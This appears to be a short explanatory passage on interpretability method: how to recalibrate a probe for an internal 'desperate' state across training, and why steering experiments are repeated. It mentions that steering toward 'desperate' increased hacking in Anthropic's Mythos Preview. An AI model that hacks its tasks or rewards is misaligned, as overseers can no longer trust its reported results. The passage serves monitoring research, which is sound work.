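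To compare a probe's readings from before and after training, researchers should first run both versions of the model on the same reference texts, such as stories about desperate and calm characters. If the old probe no longer separates the desperate stories from the calm ones, they need to fit a new probe. The two probes may use different scales, so the new probe's readings should be expressed relative to its readings on the reference texts.

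A probe that passes this check can still mislead, because retraining may have changed how a state affects behavior. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during Mythos Preview's later training. Researchers should therefore repeat the steering experiments on the retrained model. If steering toward "desperate" no longer increases hacking, a low "desperate" reading isn't evidence that the model is less likely to hack.
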